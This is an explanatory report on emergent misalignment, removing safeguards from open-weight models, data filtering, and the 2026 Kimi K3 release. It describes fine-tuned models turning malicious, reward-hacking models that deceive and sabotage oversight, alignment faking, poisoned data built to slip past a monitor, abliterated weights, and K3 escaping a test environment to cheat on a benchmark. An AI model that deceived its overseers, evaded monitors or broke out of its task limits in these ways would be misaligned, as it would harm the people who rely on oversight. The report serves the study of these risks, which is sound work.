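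OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o on its servers, so these experiments did not require the model's weights. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect appeared even in the version that Alibaba had not yet trained to act as an assistant, so it is not simply a by-product of safety training.

The amount of data is small, with less than an eighth as many examples as the Stanford team used to make Alpaca.

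### How small the model and the change can be

Edward Turner and colleagues showed later in 2025 that the effect does not require a large model. According to a summary by Betley and colleagues, Turner's team fine-tuned chat models from three families, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. The smallest model would take up about a quarter of a gigabyte if stored at four bits per weight, which fits on any recent phone.

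They also found that a tiny alteration is enough. A layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every grid separately. A cheaper method leaves W as it is and adds a correction made from far fewer numbers. In the smallest version, called a rank-1 adapter, the correction is a single column of numbers b multiplied by a single row a:

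W′ = W + ba

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, but b and a together contain only 10,000 numbers. Every weight in W can still change, but all the changes have to follow one pattern. In a model with 14 billion weights, 10,000 numbers are less than a millionth of the total. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of this kind. So few numbers can't hold much new knowledge about how to be malicious, which suggests that the adapter mostly brings out something the model had already learned.

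If the effect grew with model size, that would matter a great deal for frontier-level models. Turner and colleagues found that it did in two of their three model families, in line with Betley and colleagues' results for OpenAI's models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, points the other way. The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and tested the 104 resulting models on 3,202 items. The items covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and excluded the subject of the training data.

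For each behaviour they calculated how far the model had moved towards the worst possible score:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before and 75% afterwards, Δ is 0.5, because the rate has risen half of the way from 50% to 100%. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for the fairly small Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It was 0.306 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, and Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship between Δ and model size.

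The two newest models changed least, but that is weak evidence that newer models resist the effect. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapter left large parts of it untouched. Gemma-4-31B barely changed on most behaviours but shifted by 0.425 on deception. The team ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Kimi K3 has forty times as many weights as the largest of the eight models. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a form of the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model much larger than any of the eight.

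### Why bad behaviour spreads

Researchers at OpenAI think that the training brings out a character the model could already play. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the version trained on car-maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

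The team then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", had become much stronger. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

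On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text. Imitating a bad character is an easy way to fit thousands of examples of bad advice, and the model then picks up the character's other habits too. That would explain how changing 10,000 numbers can affect a model's answers on so many subjects.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, the team measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more malicious answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Models that the team only instructed to play an evil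 character showed no such trend.

The form of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

The two accounts are closer than they sound, since questions that resemble the training data might bring out the character more strongly. But they have different implications for a model's aims. A malicious character that the model played everywhere would be fairly close to a stable disposition, and closer than a habit that fades as the subject moves away from the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions, which fits the habit account better.

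GPT-4chan is probably not a case of emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on selected human-written web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Wang and colleagues likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only under limited conditions. Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on human-written posts. His model also did well on TruthfulQA, while Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models became less truthful on that test.

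### Data that looks harmless

Recent work shows the limits of screening training data to prevent this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic had a Claude model write data to misalign a small research model while getting past a monitor similar to those the company uses. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that poisoned examples that have little effect alone can plant a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean ones. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes misalignment passing from one model to another through lists of numbers, even after researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

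Someone who wants to misalign a downloaded model doesn't need these disguises, because nobody inspects the data on a private computer. The disguises matter more to companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models, and to people who fine-tune a model on a stranger's dataset and could misalign it without meaning to.

### From bad answers to lasting goals

Suppose that a modified model gives a misaligned answer 20% of the time, independently at each step of a task. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one misaligned step is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so nobody should trust it with anything important. The chance that all ten steps are misaligned is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. In practice, long runs of misaligned steps would be more common than this, because each step depends on the model's earlier output and tends to resemble it. But even ten misaligned steps in a row might be unrelated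 to one another, so a 20% score on eight questions does not show that the model would pursue a plan.

Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and they warn that their tests may not predict a model's ability to do harm in practice. The scoring is also rough. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the AI model they used as a judge.

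Emergent misalignment depends heavily on the format of the question, which leftover associations from training explain better than a harmful goal does. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers in the form of computer code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model they had trained on insecure code. A model with a harmful goal should pursue it whatever the format. It might hide the goal most of the time to avoid detection, but it would be odd for it to reveal the goal because someone asked for a particular layout.

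The evidence on competence is mixed. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, most models kept nearly all their ability on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The most misaligned one, Ministral-3-14B, lost almost seven percentage points, and the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by as much as 26.5 points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that this kind of fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. A model that is less coherent and can't keep its characters apart would probably be bad at scheming. The shift was also smallest for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where Δ never exceeded 0.176.

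Some experiments that come closer to goal-directed behaviour used a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. A model trained this way can learn to cheat, for example by fooling the test that checks its code. Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real programming problems. These models scored zero on the usual misalignment questions but were more inclined to deceive people and sabotage oversight. A questionnaire can therefore also understate the danger, since a model may pass it and still misbehave when given a task.

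In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks from the company's production training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also cooperated with malicious actors, faked agreement with their training and tried to sabotage safety research. Sabotage requires purposeful action within a task, so it is better evidence of something like a goal than praise for Nazis is. It still doesn't show that a model would keep pursuing one aim for days across many different tasks. The training was also far more elaborate than fine-tuning on 6,000 finished examples.

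Someone who wants a model with a lasting harmful goal could train it on that goal directly instead of relying on side effects, or put the goal in its instructions and remove its tendency to refuse. Emergent misalignment is weak evidence about how well either method would work, because none of the people who produced it were trying to build a competent agent.

### How easily retraining reverses the effect

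A little more fine-tuning nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, so the original fine-tuning probably had not given the model a deep new goal. Wang and colleagues took a version misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the rate to 0.5%. The team limited its conclusion to this type of misalignment.

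Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model, which then appeared to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again after realigning it.

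Retraining can also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested several supposed fixes, first with the usual questions and then with versions containing a reminder of the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the reminder could be as slight as a request to answer in a code template.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a reminder |
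|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 benign examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row revises one of Betley and colleagues' original findings. Their control models, trained on insecure code for teaching, had looked harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained this way was not, while GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The first two rows undermine the idea that a large share of good data keeps a model safe. The mixed models looked nearly as good as the originals on the usual questions.

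Retraining afterward worked much better than mixing. The 0.41% rate is about one answer in 240, and it applies only when the question resembles the old training data. A rate that low makes the original change look shallow, though a company whose model answers millions of questions a day would still want to know about it.

All these repairs depend on someone wanting to make them. A company that accidentally misaligns its own model can retrain it cheaply if it notices the problem, but a person who misaligned a downloaded model on purpose has no reason to. Because retraining is so easy, anyone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safety training, unless the developer can make the weights harder to change before publishing them.

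## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: can developers limit what others do with released weights

Once a model's weights are public, any protection has to be in the weights themselves. Developers have tried training models to refuse dangerous requests and keeping dangerous material out of the training text so that models never learn it. Refusals have proved easy to undo. Filtering the training text works better, but it only limits what a model knows and does little to stop people from giving it harmful goals.

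### Why refusals are weak protection

Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests after it has already learned chemistry, biology and programming, and this safety training changes the model comparatively little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. Someone can therefore fine-tune the model to stop refusing without teaching it anything dangerous.

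Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which try to make a finished model forget a subject, but other researchers have reversed them with fewer than 100 examples, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

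*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because an incompetent model is not much use to a criminal. For every model, including the hardened ones, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

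Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. A company deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know what its model could do if it never refused a request.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Six years after it held back GPT-2, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion weights that fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Companies had usually judged the safety of open models by how often they refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that this measures only the released version, which determined attackers will change. The OpenAI team therefore decided to modify the model themselves, as an attacker would.

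OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. Such an adversary might therefore lack expertise more than money.

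The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and expert material, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

OpenAI's safety policy sets a "High" threshold for dangerous abilities, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared its modified models with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most help people could get from the hosted model by tricking it. They also compared the biology results with those of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

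| Biology test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Modified gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

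The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them, so its score considerably understated its ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The training made much less difference to hacking. On professional-level challenges, the modified model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model completed any of five simulated network break-ins unaided. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor time management, trouble using its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

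OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified models did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. The company also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision.

### How much the test can show

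OpenAI used its best training methods for the exercise and asked outside experts to review the work. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve they had marked as most urgent. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of the model. Attack methods may also have improved since 2025. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

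The comparison with o3 could understate how much gpt-oss added, because outsiders cannot use o3 without its refusals and may get less by tricking the hosted version. But the team did not fine-tune the Chinese models, which probably made them look less capable than they would be in an attacker's hands and made gpt-oss look like a larger addition.

### The rising baseline

OpenAI at first compared the modified gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while testing was still under way. OpenAI tested them too, found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The marginal effect of the release had shrunk because other companies had published stronger models, not because gpt-oss had become safer.

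This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but the added risk can accumulate when every company reasons this way in turn. Suppose each company may publish a model that scores up to three points higher on a dangerous skill than the best open model available. After ten releases, the best open model could score thirty points higher than it did at the start.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, crediting the idea to Alaga and Chen (2025). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope, because badly protected models are already widespread and almost anything looks acceptable by comparison. Wallace and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method, writing that developers should also consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could otherwise gradually push open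 models to dangerous levels.

The objection is closely related to the unilateralist's curse. The least cautious company can raise the baseline for everyone, and more careful companies can then cite its model to justify publishing their own.

An absolute limit would stop the climb. In the example, a limit of twenty points above the starting level would rule out the seventh release. But a limit binds only the companies that accept it. If a rival publishes a model above the limit, a company that still observes the limit gives up the benefits of its own release and prevents little harm.

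gpt-oss passed both kinds of test, since OpenAI also judged it to be below High, so the objection does not show that releasing it was a mistake. It does show why a company shouldn't rely on the comparison with other open models alone. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative rise in abilities calls for a different release threshold. OpenAI's absolute limit may also become hard to meet. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High. Developers who want to keep publishing weights would then need models that lack the dangerous ability, however willing they are to help.

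### Deep Ignorance

In the same month, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported an attempt to build such models. A team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed text related to biological weapons from the training data.

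Deep Ignorance used a list of technical terms to flag any document that contained at least two of them. This search let through about 92% of the main training documents. One version of the filter discarded everything it flagged. Another used a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to review some of the flagged documents and keep those that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

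To avoid spreading dangerous information, Deep Ignorance tested its models on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would get 46% of the questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

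The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 305 million tokens of specialised biology over 10,000 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with the best defences added after they were trained. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated one of those added defences.

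The attack was small in absolute terms. It used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get. The biology dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. The cost and expertise required might stop an amateur but probably wouldn't stop a government.

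The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered ones. An additional defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this in unmodified models. But no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

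O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the information could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search more effectively in their own field than novices do, and a model with knowledge of biology may have the same advantage over one without it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The question matters because many models now come with search tools, and web browsing was an important part of OpenAI's biology test.

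### Why OpenAI's filtering did less

OpenAI had also filtered biological material from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the data from several biology sources, but the effect was hard to see. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. After the team removed both models' refusals, the models performed about equally well on biology.

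One likely reason is that a model can still learn a subject from half of the material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison is inconclusive. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, which companies rarely publish.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess answers.

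### Missing knowledge and changed aims

Filtering suits a subject like virology, which has its own vocabulary and takes up a small part of the training text. Text about goals is much harder to separate out, because novels, histories and newspapers are full of people who want money or power, deceive their rivals and refuse to be stopped. A developer who removed all of this would have little text left about human beings, and the model would probably understand its users very badly.

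Goals are also far easier to restore than knowledge. The practical knowledge needed to work with a dangerous virus might be spread over thousands of papers, but a user can state a harmful goal in one sentence. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour with little data, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed.

Some direct evidence suggests that filtering works less well on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that removed toxic and other harmful text before training. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs precise facts to help with a technical task but not to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. However, the studies they compare used different models and filters.

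General agency, meaning the ability to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over a long task, is just as hard to remove. Companies train for it because customers pay for models that can work unaided. In OpenAI's hacking test, the lack of it seems to have held gpt-oss back more than any gap in its knowledge of hacking. A later model could therefore get better at hacking through improvements in general agency alone. Filtering can still help somewhat, and Moonshot reduced the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. But defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Casper and colleagues list separating the two by filtering as an unsolved problem.

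A filtered model is less useful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Filtering would be a much smaller obstacle to someone building a model that keeps itself running, earns money and buys more computing power. Such a model needs to write code and use the web, which it could do without knowing any virology.

### How far tamper resistance has come

Published figures often overstate the strength of defences. Casper and colleagues, who set out sixteen open technical problems in March 2026, found that researchers proposing a new defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers test such defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The original researchers may have tested too few kinds of attack, or chosen settings that weakened the attack. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general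 knowledge and fluency.

Recent work has therefore focused on the period before a model is finished. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words or word fragments about medicine from the training data, instead of whole documents. It then measured how much retraining a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing this filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing an unlearning method. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found with a different subject and measure.

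The same experiments suggest that filtering may protect frontier-level models less well. As models grew, hostile users needed less retraining relative to the original training, although filtering weakened more slowly than unlearning did. *DETER* (2026) tries to make the model harder to retrain on the excluded subject by using the excluded material during the original training. It also notes that stronger fine-tuning settings can greatly reduce the durability that earlier studies reported.

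Companies appear to have adopted few of these ideas. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of tampering, and none mentioned training models to resist it. Some companies may have done more than they reported.

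As of November 2026, Tse and colleagues still ranked filtering among the most durable defences available, while noting that researchers do not yet know which training text produces which abilities. Developers can only filter a model's training text before they train it. Filtering also loses most of its value as soon as another company publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered text.

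## Kimi K3, 2026: one company publishes near-frontier weights

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. At first it offered K3 only on its own servers, but it promised to publish the weights by 27 July and did so that day. Objectors therefore had eleven days' notice of the release, which they had not had with LLaMA or Miqu. During that time government researchers tested the model, American officials talked about restrictions, and much of the technology industry defended open weights.

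### How close K3 came to the frontier

Moonshot AI admitted in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed the two best closed models overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores below come from its *Kimi K3* model card, the description that accompanies the weights. GLM-5.2 is the Chinese open-weight model from the month before.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
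|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Long programming tasks (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Office work (AA-Briefcase, Elo rating) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1260 |

K3's lead on long programming tasks may not be real, because Fable 5 fell back to a reduced mode on 35% of those tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also ranks K3 second to Fable 5 on office work. K3 trails by 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 45% of comparisons with Fable 5.

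The last column matters more for judging how much difference publishing K3 made. GLM-5.2 was already close to the best models at answering science questions, so K3 added little there. On the two programming tests, K3 scored 21 and 29 points higher than GLM-5.2.

OpenAI's gpt-oss had failed at long hacking tasks because it managed its time poorly and gave up too early. Moonshot trained K3 specifically for long tasks in general. In one demonstration, K3 spent 48 hours designing a small computer chip without human help, and the design worked in simulation. The ability to keep working on a long task is useful to almost any customer, and also to someone who wants a model to pursue a harmful goal unattended.

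Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish. Three days after the launch it stopped accepting new subscriptions, because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3. In *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing weights lets a company use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Other firms can run K3 on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could, while Moonshot keeps selling subscriptions and access to its servers. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this to how the Chinese company Huawei expanded in telecoms, and expects Chinese AI companies to profit from the products they sell around the free weights.

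### What testers found before the weights came out

Neither the launch post nor the model card reports any safety tests. The closest thing to a warning is a note in the launch post about "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Moonshot advises developers to spell out the limits they want, which helps only if they want limits.

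Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's hacking skills while it was still a hosted model. They published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). To measure how far the model could get towards a working attack, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. They also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

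The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench average for the leading American models, so the table includes that average.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws from which the model gained the power to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
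| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 tries | Not given | Up to 7 in 10 tries |

K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models at hacking and ahead of the best open one. It completed the attack in only one of ten tries, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who could start afresh after each failure would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 tries. But a real company might notice the first failure, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

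The table also exaggerates how much better an ordinary criminal could do with an American model than with K3. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

However, the institutes tested K3 as Moonshot served it. They did not retrain it to be better at hacking, the way OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, so the results are not an upper limit on what people could do with the weights. The tests also covered only hacking, not biology.

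Moonshot had announced the release date before anyone outside the company could test the model, and gave no sign that a bad test result would change it. The think tank CEPA describes a voluntary framework under which US AI companies give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release. For Kimi K3, eleven days were enough for two hacking tests, but a full assessment that included retraining would probably have taken longer.

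### What people did with the weights

Once the weights were public, other people could alter K3 and study it without Moonshot's filters. *Kimi K3 Abliterated* describes a version that a third party modified to refuse fewer requests. It recommends using this version for safety research and controlled testing, but anyone who downloads the file can ignore this advice.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's servers, where a filter screens requests, with the official weights on another company's servers without a filter. Outsiders can't make this comparison with a closed model. But the second version also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so a difference in behaviour might come from either change.

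Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that in August K3 broke out of a test environment and went online to find the answers to a benchmark. K3 was cheating at its assigned task, which is far from pursuing an aim of its own for weeks. Still, it went beyond the limits of that task, though no one had trained it to be malicious.

### The argument in Washington

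Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers, much as the Stanford team had trained Alpaca. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips that American export rules restrict.

The Decoder argues that K3's uneven results support the first accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 could have learned programming and office work from Fable's answers, but not hacking. That is possible, but a company that focused on the skills customers pay for would probably see the same pattern.

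According to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration seemed certain by 24 July to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Press reports suggested that officials were also considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that the US government was still weighing restrictions in mid-August.

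More than 250 organisations joined Microsoft in signing its open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By August the signatories included Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. The letter discusses open weights in general and does not mention K3 or China.

The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights on release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they still opposed a ban. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that open models let many more people find and fix weaknesses. They also warned that relying on a few closed models gives a few companies control of critical technology that outsiders can't properly inspect. Open weights let a hospital or factory choose its own model, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier.

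A break-in at Hugging Face the same week gave them a good example. According to The Decoder, the attackers were OpenAI models acting autonomously, so keeping weights private had not prevented the attack. The investigators' reliance on GLM-5.2 shows that defenders sometimes need a model that its developer can't restrict. But attackers benefit from the same freedom, so this case can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

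Although OpenAI signed the letter, Dean Ball, by then its head of strategic futures, was much less enthusiastic about open weights. He called K3 a very good model, but wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. He also thought that free models discourage companies from investing in better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models. Ball fears that power will become concentrated in governments, while the letter's signatories worry that a few companies will hold it.

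### Amodei's reply and the charge of self-interest

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models might be badly aligned, risks he thought open weights could make worse. But he saw no point in forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models, because "bad actors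 are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He proposed three measures instead. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop smugglers. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

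Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, but was less confident that wide access favours defenders. He expected attackers to have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Attackers have less of an advantage in software, because a company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but who gets access first still matters. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies first. Defenders get no head start when a company publishes weights, because attackers get them at the same time.

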